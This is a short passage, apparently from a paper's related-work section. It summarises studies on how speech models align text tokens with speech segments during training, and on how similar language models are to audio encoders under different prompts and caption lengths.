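*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) followed speech models of different sizes through training. It matched each text token to the slice of speech with the most similar vector. Across model sizes, the order of the matching slices became closer to the order of the text as training went on. This shows that the models learn in a similar way, but it doesn't measure how much each model shares between speech and text.

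Comparisons between separate language models and audio encoders give conflicting results. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, similarity to audio encoders also rose with model size when the language models were given a prompt about hearing. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, similarity to an audio encoder hardly changed as the language models got stronger. This may be because the audio captions in that study were very short, and a better language model can't recover details of a sound that its caption leaves out.
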